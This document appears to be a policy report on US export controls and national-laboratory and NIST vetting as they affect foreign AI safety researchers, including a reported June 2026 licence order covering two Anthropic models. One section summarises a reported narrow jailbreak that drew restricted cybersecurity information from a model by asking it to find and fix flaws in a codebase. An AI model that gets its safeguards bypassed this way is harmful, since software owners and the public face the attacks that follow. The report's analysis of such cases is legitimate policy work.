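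The House passed H.R. 2683 on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists it in the Senate Banking Committee, where a companion bill from Senator David McCormick has also been pending since December 2025. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

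The November 2026 rule has narrowed the old position on renting computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that this doesn't entirely overturn the earlier opinions. The rule has little direct effect on individual researchers, because the test is where a customer company has its headquarters. It doesn't cover a Chinese citizen who uses a model at an American laboratory.

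### Receiving a dangerous answer during a test

Export law is most awkward for researchers who test whether a model can help make weapons. Suppose a tester with a Chinese passport asks a helpful-only model how to produce a listed pathogen, and it gives a correct, unpublished method. The Commerce Control List covers technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, so the answer could be a deemed export to China. Just Security makes this point about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber tests, even where the model itself is not export-controlled.

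Most answers wouldn't qualify as controlled technology. A wrong method isn't required to make the pathogen, and a correct one copied from a textbook is already published. The case is harder when a model combines scattered public facts into a working method that no person has written down, because it is unsettled whether the law would treat that method as published. The employer has to obtain a licence before the release, but it can't know what the answer will contain until the tester has read it.

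The rules are slightly less strict for cyber tests. The list controls technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software designed to defeat a computer's protections, but it exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. A foreign tester who uses a model to find a flaw and reports it to the software's maker can probably rely on this exemption. A tester who collects working attack methods to measure how fast models are improving has a weaker claim to it, though a separate licence exception may cover some of the work.

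The State Department's rules create a harder problem, since a tester can't always tell in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. A question about an ordinary pathogen might produce an answer about a weaponised one. Just Security suggests that the policy of denial may require developers to exclude Chinese nationals from work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, such as some biological tests, while still letting them use models generally. This could leave the work of a Chinese specialist in deceptive AI almost unchanged, but a Chinese virologist might lose the main part of the job.

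### Whether an intention to publish helps

Universities avoid most deemed-export problems by relying on the fundamental research exclusion. It comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985 after several years of debate over whether the Soviet Union was learning too much from open American science. Officials had tried to keep foreign scientists out of some conferences and university laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities accounted for little of the leakage and that openness helped American science more than secrecy would.

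The directive made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If the government needed to protect the results of federally funded fundamental research, it had to classify them. Officials could not restrict unclassified results unless a statute allowed it. That exception left export law in place, so researchers today rely on the fundamental research exclusion in the export regulations rather than on the directive.

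The EAR's fundamental research exclusion covers technology or software that "arises during, or results from, fundamental research", in the wording of the section 734.8 heading on CustomsMobile. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Since 2016 the EAR has not required them to work at a university, so a company scientist or an independent evaluator can qualify. The ITAR exclusion covers only research at accredited American universities.

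A Chinese doctoral student in Boston might want to study whether a closed model's activations reveal when it is lying, and plan to publish everything. If BIS has placed the model under control, the student could not lawfully do this work, even though the fundamental research exclusion would leave them free to publish the findings. The exclusion does not cover the weights, because they came from a company rather than from the student's research. Under a note to section 734.8, it does not apply to controlled technology or software released in order to conduct fundamental research.

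The researcher's agreement with the developer can also end the exclusion. The developer may check a draft for its own proprietary information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. But if the developer can block the findings themselves, the researcher is no longer free to publish and the exclusion no longer applies. Developers have good reasons to want that power when a paper describes how to defeat their safeguards.

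A safety researcher who gets a model to produce a new route to a pathogen should not publish it, but the result is then not "intended to be published", so the ordinary export rules apply to it. The exclusion therefore works badly for tests of whether models can help build weapons, though it works well for a study of how models represent honesty. A university could try to keep a weapons test within the exclusion by publishing only the scores and the method, but the exclusion would not cover the answers that a foreign student had to read to produce those scores.

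The same student could avoid nearly all of this by studying a model whose weights are already public, because those weights fall outside the EAR and the exclusion would cover the findings. This works well for questions about language models in general, but a student who wants to know whether a particular closed model deceives its users has to study that model.

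## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

The June 2026 order was the first by the US government to apply export controls to an AI model itself, after years of applying them to chips. It lasted eighteen days, no court ruled on it, and the Commerce Department kept the option of imposing such controls again.

### From release to reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered a Mythos model too disruptive for all but a handful of organisations, but it now offered the public a version with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had worked with it to test Fable 5 and had approved the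 release.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to produce cybersecurity information that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the Treasury Secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by IBTimes UK. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

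Officials gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes, according to NDTV's *US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which drew on reporting by the New York Times. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained subject to the controls.

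On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases future models. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

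### Green-card holders were outside the order

Anthropic's public statement referred to "foreign nationals", but Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces that term to the export regulations, whose definition excludes green-card holders, so those at Anthropic needed no licence. The 26 June letter made this less clear by exempting "foreign national employees", but that exemption could not extend the licence requirement to green-card holders.

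The table shows which models required a licence before Anthropic could give each person access.

| Person | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US citizen or green-card holder | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Anthropic employee on a work visa | Both | Fable 5 | Neither |
| Visa holder at an organisation on the list | Both | Fable 5 | Neither |
| Visa holder at a university or evaluator not on the list | Both | Both | Neither |

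For four days, then, a British engineer working at Anthropic on a visa could lawfully use Mythos 5, the more powerful model, but not Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards. The reported fault was in Fable 5's safeguards, and foreign staff who might have repaired it could not lawfully test the repair on that model.

### The reported jailbreak

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials believed the Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that made this more likely. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort after Amodei refused.

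Anthropic answered that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. The company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities, and that no developer can currently make a model immune to narrow ones. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

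The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and whoever asked for the fix can use the flaw to attack unpatched copies of the software. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's paper, told the Wall Street Journal that the technique was standard defensive prompting. The government has published no evidence to the contrary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler cited CAISI when pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis. Anthropic has the stronger technical argument on the public record, though officials may have had classified test results they could not share.

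Even if the officials were right about the jailbreak, nationality was an odd basis for restricting access. A jailbreak works just as well for an American user, and Anthropic's foreign staff could already use Mythos 5 without a jailbreak. Officials probably used export law because it was the fastest tool available. It gave Commerce no obvious power to recall a product from Americans, but a ban on foreign users had the same effect because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else.

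### Two legal grounds and an abandoned lawsuit

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The letter also relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, under which BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

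Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to cover every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. Lutnick also did not identify any controlled item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would help someone make or use, although the legal definition of technology depends on one.

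A Harvard Law Review essay doubts that a foreigner who types a prompt and reads the answer has received the model at all, because BIS does not count potential access as a release. Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts the object code of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison is good but not perfect, because Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models through distillation.

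Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework at least plausible and asked what the government meant to control. A control on the weights would fit the law best. It would not affect customers, who never receive the weights, but it would affect Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The government could also argue that particular outputs, such as working attack code, are controlled technology, but that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters had failed. The order's legal basis was therefore weakest for ordinary customers and stronger for staff who handle weights, including safety researchers who study a model's internals. Even for these staff the law is unsettled, since weights might count as object code.

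Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government on 23 June. It had lost access to Fable 5, which it was building into its products, because it employed developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that no export classification covers a cloud-hosted model. It also argued that the model was protected as "informational material", which Congress has exempted from sanctions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

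Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. None of the legal questions has been answered, and they may stay open for a long time, because an is-informed letter takes effect at once and the government can withdraw it before a judge rules.

Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters don't require formal approval from the Defense, State and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, and that this letter had no interagency review. A single department can therefore bar every foreign researcher at a company, though a licence to let one of them back in can require review by the other three.

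### What researchers lost

The best-documented effect is the loss of access. Every outside researcher lost access to both models, whatever their nationality. Anthropic's staff on visas were barred from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for eighteen days. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that some Anthropic employees still couldn't use the company's most advanced models in late June. The order's terms also covered UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

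IBTimes UK reported that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for research on what happens inside AI models, was exempt from the order as a green-card holder, and that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was not. Anthropic did not confirm either claim.

Reporting at the time did not identify any safety project that stopped. Foreign staff who worked on Fable 5's safeguards or measured Mythos 5's abilities presumably had to pause their work or hand it to colleagues, but work on Anthropic's other models could continue. Employees spent the first week trying to find out what had happened. According to NDTV, managers changed their explanation several times, and one employee wrote, "Does anyone know what to believe?"

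More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering defensive work. Their objection is credible, but they lost this tool for finding flaws because of the worldwide shutdown, which affected Americans as much as anyone. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it would have cut off only foreign nationals, and the ban might have lasted longer because American customers would have had less reason to complain.

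The AI critic Gary Marcus expected many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Albergotti wrote that a general rule of this kind could make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. The order ended too soon to test either prediction.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models. Its figures count foreign-born and foreign-trained staff, so they overstate the share that such a ban would exclude. The paper also treats the Chinese company Z.ai's release of an open model the day after the order as a response to it. The marketing may have been a response, but Z.ai must have built the model well before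 the order.

### The earlier proposal and the other companies

Before the June executive order on AI, administration officials had proposed barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether. Companies objected and the order omitted the proposal, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites. Ten days after the order, the Anthropic letter imposed much the same bar at one company, so employees elsewhere had reason to think officials had not dropped the proposal.

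OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which relays this account from The Information, mentions no promise in return. By early July the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies. These would clarify who gets access to new models inside the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). The only known concession for foreign staff is in the 26 June letter, which applied to Anthropic and the organisations on its list.

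### Approval partner by partner

Under the 26 June letter, access to Mythos 5 depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality. A Chinese citizen at a company on the approved list could use the model, but a Canadian at a university not on the list could not. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

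OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without an export order. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. The limits ended in early July. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said of government approval, "No such permission is required or granted."

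However, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that sources told CNBC the government now decides who may join Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the programmes that give selected partners early or less restricted access. The White House calls participation voluntary, but Kessler reminded Congress in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignores the executive order's process. After what happened to Anthropic, a company would take a large risk by refusing.

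An approved list built around critical infrastructure leaves little room for academics and small evaluators. A university group that studies deception in AI models doesn't operate such infrastructure and may have nobody in Washington to argue its case. Such groups regained access to Fable 5 in July along with everyone else, but they can't measure a model's full capabilities with its safeguards on. A developer could ask officials to add a small evaluator to the list, but the evaluator would then need approval from both the company it is testing and the government, and either could refuse without giving a reason.

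Company employees could face a similar limit. Under the voluntary framework, submitted models would reportedly stay in high-security environments during a 30-day government review, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) interpreted "employees" as the developer's own staff. If so, the limit could also apply to Americans and interrupt the safety team's work in the last month before release, when its findings can most easily change the product.

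### Unreleased models stayed open to foreign staff

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's export controls, objected that the June order covered too little because Lutnick had named two models but not their successors. Its *Under the Radar* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical "Mythos 5.5". A foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 could have freely used this stronger model, and the government might not have known it existed. The institute cites reports that a real successor finished training in late June without any controls. It estimates that, as of early 2026, companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones.

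The institute is right about the gap, since barring foreign staff from a released model while they worked on its replacement did almost nothing to reduce any danger they posed. Its account of that danger is weaker. It suggests that perhaps as many as half of the researchers at top AI companies are unvetted Chinese nationals, but Just Security notes that company-level figures are not public.

The institute's proposed remedies would require or encourage companies to tell the government about their strongest internal models and, in some versions, to give it access. None would remove foreign staff, but an official who accepted the institute's reasoning could easily extend the next is-informed letter to unreleased models. Foreign safety researchers would then lose much more than they did in June, because they test unreleased models before launch.

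## How US national laboratories and NIST vet foreign visitors and staff

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and three of the labs design US nuclear weapons. The government relies on the labs' weapons scientists when it tests models for nuclear risks, and academics need the supercomputers because few universities can afford to run very large models. NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, includes CAISI, which tests models for the government. Foreign researchers can join much of the unclassified work at the labs and NIST without a clearance, but they must first pass a separate screening.

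### Applying for a job at Berkeley Lab

Suppose Berkeley Lab, which does no weapons work, offers a post to a Chinese citizen who has just finished a doctorate on deception in language models. The offer would depend on a review under Order 142.3C, which the Energy Department issued on 31 March 2026 to replace a 2021 version. The review would be required even if the researcher worked from home, because the order also covers remote access to the department's information and technology.

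The Department of Energy classes China as a "country of risk", a category within its list of sensitive countries, so a Chinese researcher has to complete a long questionnaire. The researcher must list every email address and phone number, ten years of jobs without a gap, past and present citizenships, patents, contact details for doctoral advisers, and all published papers with their co-authors, who can number in the hundreds on a single AI benchmark paper. The researcher must also state whether they have taken money from a country-of-risk government in the past seven years or ever served in its armed forces or security services, and whether close relatives work for that government. The department requires the same answers from any foreign national who was born in a country of risk or works for an organisation based there. A British applicant with no such ties submits a full CV and some contact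 and citizenship details.

Laboratory staff enter each request in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System (FACTS), the department's database. They record what information the researcher will see, which areas of the site they will enter, and which of the department's programmes the work serves. Only US citizens may use FACTS, so a foreign group leader can't look up the progress of their own recruit's request.

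Officials then compare the proposed work with the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of emerging fields that the department wants to protect although neither classification nor export law covers them. The order itself lists no restricted fields, so whether AI is restricted depends on the matrix. Even if the matrix allowed AI research, a safety project could need extra checks because the order also treats export-controlled subjects and information about weaknesses in computer systems as sensitive. A study of how a model represents honesty would probably avoid both categories, but a test of whether a model can break into networks might fall into at least one.

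If the work is in a restricted field, the head of the department's local office must first agree to the request. Otherwise the laboratory drops it, possibly before anyone has examined the researcher's history. If the local head agrees, the laboratory writes a justification explaining how the access would benefit the United States, and an under secretary makes the final decision. The department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence also runs a deeper background check with the intelligence agencies.

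Researchers from countries of risk need an "indices check" even when their field is unrestricted. In this check, the counterintelligence office asks other agencies whether they hold information on the person. A counterintelligence officer advises whoever will approve the request but can't veto it. If local managers disagree with the officer, the dispute goes to more senior officials and can reach an under secretary. This lets officials weigh the scientific value of the work against the risk, which a fixed nationality rule doesn't allow.

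A US citizen must give the final approval. If a laboratory's director is a foreign national, the department delegates the decision to someone else. Approval for a Chinese researcher lasts at most two years and ends earlier if their visa expires. Berkeley Lab repeats the review every two years, and employees must pass it to keep their jobs.

Approval also comes with limits on the researcher's role. Nationals of countries of risk can't host visitors from any country on the sensitive list, and they need a waiver to supervise a contractor employee who holds a clearance. A Chinese scientist qualified to lead a safety team could therefore need a waiver to manage its cleared members and be unable to host some of its collaborators. Approval at one laboratory doesn't carry over to another.

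Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days to review people from sensitive countries. It reports that reviews take almost that long, and it can't expedite them. On-site job interviews require separate approval, so the lab suggests interviewing candidates by video in the meantime. Sixty days is about a quarter of the average wait for a top-secret clearance.

These rules have become stricter in the past year. Since December 2025, visitors from sensitive countries have needed the department's approval before they arrive, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). In September 2026 the laboratory also began registering visitors from every other country. These visitors don't have to wait for approval, but preparing and submitting their paperwork takes about 21 days.

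### The exemption for user facilities

The same Chinese researcher would face a lighter review as a user of one of the laboratory's user facilities. These are large shared instruments, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, that outside scientists apply to use. Order 142.3C exempts research under a user agreement from the risk-matrix review at most of these facilities, but not at those in the nuclear-weapons laboratories. The order's other requirements still apply.

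The table compares several cases at a laboratory outside the weapons complex.

| Researcher | Indices check | Enhanced review if the field is restricted | Longest approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese citizen on the staff | Before access | Yes | Two years |
| Chinese citizen using a shared facility | Before access | No | Two years |
| Citizen of another sensitive country using a shared facility, non-sensitive subject | Can follow access | No | Two years |
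| British citizen with no sensitive ties, non-sensitive subject, ordinary area | None | No | Four years |

The exemption makes some sense because a visiting user mostly brings a project and receives machine time, while an employee sees colleagues' unpublished work. It makes less sense for AI, where a rival may want the computing power itself. The exemption is valuable for safety researchers because it gives a Chinese doctoral student a realistic way to run large experiments on models with published weights, without persuading an under secretary that the work benefits the United States.

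### The ban at the nuclear-weapons laboratories

Section 3112(c) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from all but the public areas of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories with most of the weapons expertise. The same ban applies at nuclear-weapons plants and at sites that support the navy's reactors. Order 142.3C makes no exception for green-card holders.

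Laboratory officials can't waive the ban on admitting someone. To waive it, the Energy Secretary, or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration for that agency's sites, must certify to Congress's defence committees that admitting that person is in the national interest. Anyone who gets a waiver still goes through the ordinary review.

The ban makes almost no difference to classified tests of a model's nuclear knowledge, because a Chinese citizen would not have received a clearance anyway. It matters more for unclassified work. A Chinese specialist in measuring deception could apply to join a project at Berkeley but couldn't attend a working meeting about it at Livermore, even if every document discussed there was going to be published.

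### What happened after the Wen Ho Lee case

Congress imposed a similar ban in 1999, after a spying scandal at Los Alamos. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at the laboratory, was suspected of giving China the design of a modern warhead. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, and prosecutors later brought 59 charges over files he had copied. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, but prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China. The case ended in September 2000, when he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information and the judge apologised for the conditions of his detention.

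The restrictions that followed applied mostly to foreign nationals. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000 barred citizens of sensitive countries from the three weapons laboratories until officials certified that security was adequate, with case-by-case waivers in the meantime. It also required background reviews before visits, with good reason. The GAO had found in 1997 that Los Alamos and Sandia obtained background checks on only about one in twenty visitors from sensitive countries. Neither measure would have applied to Lee, who was a US citizen and a staff member with a clearance.

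The evidence that the Wen Ho Lee case hurt recruitment at the laboratories is suggestive but weak. In 2000 Asian American academic groups called for a boycott of laboratory jobs, and the New York Times reported that Asian and Asian American scientists were avoiding them. Many of these scientists were citizens, whom the visitor rules didn't cover. They were reacting to Lee's treatment and to what they saw as suspicion of their ancestry, so screening can apparently discourage people it doesn't formally exclude. The technology boom was also drawing scientists to private companies, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the case. In 2002 an Energy Department commission chaired by John Hamre warned that the department's security practices risked harming both its science and its security.

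### The proposal to cover all 17 laboratories

Some members of Congress now want to extend the ban to laboratories that do no weapons work. The 20 July 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), or GATE Act, would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from every national laboratory. The bill would cover information and technology as well as buildings, so it would also end remote use of the laboratories' supercomputers. People who already have approval would lose it on the day the bill became law.

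Green-card holders would be exempt. The Energy Secretary could grant anyone else a waiver after consulting the department's counterintelligence director and a senior FBI official and certifying that the benefits outweigh the risks. The department would have to report each waiver, with the reasons for it, to six congressional committees within 30 days. A secretary who expects to defend every waiver to those committees would probably grant few to newly qualified researchers, however useful their work.

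Representative Pat Harrigan is leading the bill and Senator Tom Cotton is backing a Senate version, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). Congress has until early January to pass either version, the same deadline as for the Remote Access Security Act.

The best figures on how many people the bill might affect come from its supporters. A letter from Cotton and Senator Mike Lee gives the department's own data on Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025 (Office of Senator Lee, 2026).

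| Type of access | Approximate number in fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Short-term visits | 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | 1,300 |
| Formal employment | 2,100 |
| Use of shared facilities, on site or remotely | More than 5,000 times |

These figures overstate how many people the GATE Act would exclude. The last row counts occasions rather than people, and one student may log in many times. The employment figure may include many green-card holders, whom the department counts as foreign nationals but the bill would exempt. The letter doesn't say how many of these people work on AI, and it asks whether any had access to export-controlled technology.

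The senators call the numbers evidence of "severe vulnerabilities" and point out that China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to cooperate with its intelligence services, even abroad. That is a fair reason to examine a researcher's ties to China closely, since officials there could threaten relatives. But the figures measure how many people had access, and the senators cite no case in their letter in which one of them stole anything. Many of those 3,400 employees and long-term researchers had presumably passed the department's checks, so the senators would need to explain what those checks are missing. A ban would avoid relying on officials' judgement, but it would also exclude everyone they had correctly judged to be safe.

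### Vetting for the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, could extend the Energy Department's screening to many more AI researchers. It is meant to link federal supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories into one research platform. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, the department must apply "uniform and stringent" rules for access to data, vet outside users strictly and follow the rules on classified information.

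The order left the details of that vetting for later. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that it didn't settle who could use the platform, or whether it would be open to science in general or reserved for national-security priorities. A Chinese academic could get anything from ordinary user access to no access at all.

Order 142.3C probably sets the minimum vetting, because it already covers a foreign national's remote access to the department's technology. A Chinese academic might avoid the risk-matrix review if the department treats the platform as a user facility, but would need an under secretary's approval if it treats the platform's models and data as restricted technology. The choice could matter a great deal to safety researchers outside the companies, since the platform might one day give academics models and computing power they can't otherwise afford.

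The mission now extends beyond the Energy Department. NIST joined in August and is contributing through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

### The three-year limit that NIST denied

In January 2026, NIST supervisors began telling foreign researchers that non-citizens could stay for no more than three years, including time already served. NIST never published the policy, which alarmed those researchers. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) made the limit public on 12 February and reported that top officials would also have to review the agreements that gave international researchers access to the laboratories.

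A science doctorate usually takes five years or more, so the limit would have kept foreign students from completing one at NIST. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) described a three-stage review. It would start in March with people from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, continue in the autumn with "medium-risk" countries, and finish by the end of the year with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Scientists understood that even green-card holders were included.

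NIST has about 4,100 visiting associates at its two main campuses, and its researchers estimated that several hundred people there were not US citizens. Physics Today counted 33 international students from NIST's two main partner universities. One senior scientist said managers had advised teams to hire a US citizen, have the foreign colleague train the new hire, and then let the colleague go. That might work for a routine procedure but would fail for an experiment that one person had spent years building.

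NIST acknowledged on 17 February that it was developing new criteria but said they had "not been finalized". In the statement, which Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) published, NIST said the criteria followed a written research-security framework. Under that framework, research or affiliations with universities and military bodies in countries such as China are signs of high risk. The reported policy was much cruder, because it would have removed a Canadian with no such ties after three years.

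Two days later, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, Democrats on the House Science Committee, wrote to NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for documents, an account of any contracts already changed, and details of any appeals process, and they told NIST to stop until Congress had considered the matter. Congress had already ordered a review of NIST's research security, which the GAO completed in 2023. The GAO recommended better disclosure of foreign ties and a check on whether staff training worked. Lofgren and McClain Delaney argued that the reported limit went far beyond these recommendations. NIST missed their deadline of 25 February.

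On 6 March Burkhardt emailed staff that there was "no explicit ban" on associates from any country and no "mandated time limit or cap" on their stay. But according to several researchers, the head of NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory had confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February, and managers had brought some researchers' end dates forward to 31 March. The most likely explanation is that NIST had begun to apply a limit and then retreated, though most of the evidence comes from anonymous staff.

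The retreat was incomplete. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported on 12 March that managers had stopped shortening agreements but hadn't restored the original dates to those already shortened. Some foreign researchers were leaving anyway, and a quantum-computing company that had used NIST's facilities announced it would leave Colorado. Burkhardt also wrote in the email that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, so a formal limit remained possible. A safety researcher choosing between NIST and a Canadian laboratory would have had good reason to worry about such a limit, even with a valid agreement.

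### CAISI was already closed to foreign employees

The three-year limit on visiting associates almost certainly didn't affect CAISI's federal employees, because CAISI was already hiring only US citizens for those jobs. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed citizenship as a requirement for a CAISI research scientist in December 2025, weeks before the first rumours of the limit.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered guest arrangements and collaborations with non-profit groups as well as ordinary jobs. A non-citizen working at CAISI as a guest would presumably have faced the same review as a visiting physicist, but the reporting on the episode didn't identify anyone in that position.

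Some CAISI posts have a much stricter requirement than citizenship. For one job assessing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, NIST required applicants to hold a current top-secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence, so an American expert without one couldn't apply and get cleared afterwards. NIST said in the job notice that it had a severe shortage of candidates for this kind of work, and the clearance rule must have made the post harder to fill.

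CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* still required employees to be citizens and listed six teams, none of them hiring. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

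By November the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Foreign researchers could never join its staff, but they could read its published work and use its test methods. Without new publications, they and most American researchers can no longer check how the government tests frontier models.

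## The China Initiative and its measured effects on scientists

National laboratories and NIST screen researchers before giving them access. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted researchers who already had access, some of them US citizens, for allegedly stealing technology or hiding their ties to China. Several research teams have since measured what happened to scientists in those years, and their results are probably the best evidence on how suspicion of foreign ties affects scientific work.

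### From trade secrets to grant applications

The China Initiative began on 1 November 2018 (Kwok, 2022, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*). Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, said it would address threats to "not only defense and intelligence targets, but also universities and research institutions" (quoted in Thorp, 2022, *The China Initiative must end*). FBI director Christopher Wray warned that China was using researchers and graduate students as "non-traditional collectors" of American technology. In April 2021 he told Congress that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases linked to the Chinese government (Los Angeles Times, 2021, *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling*).

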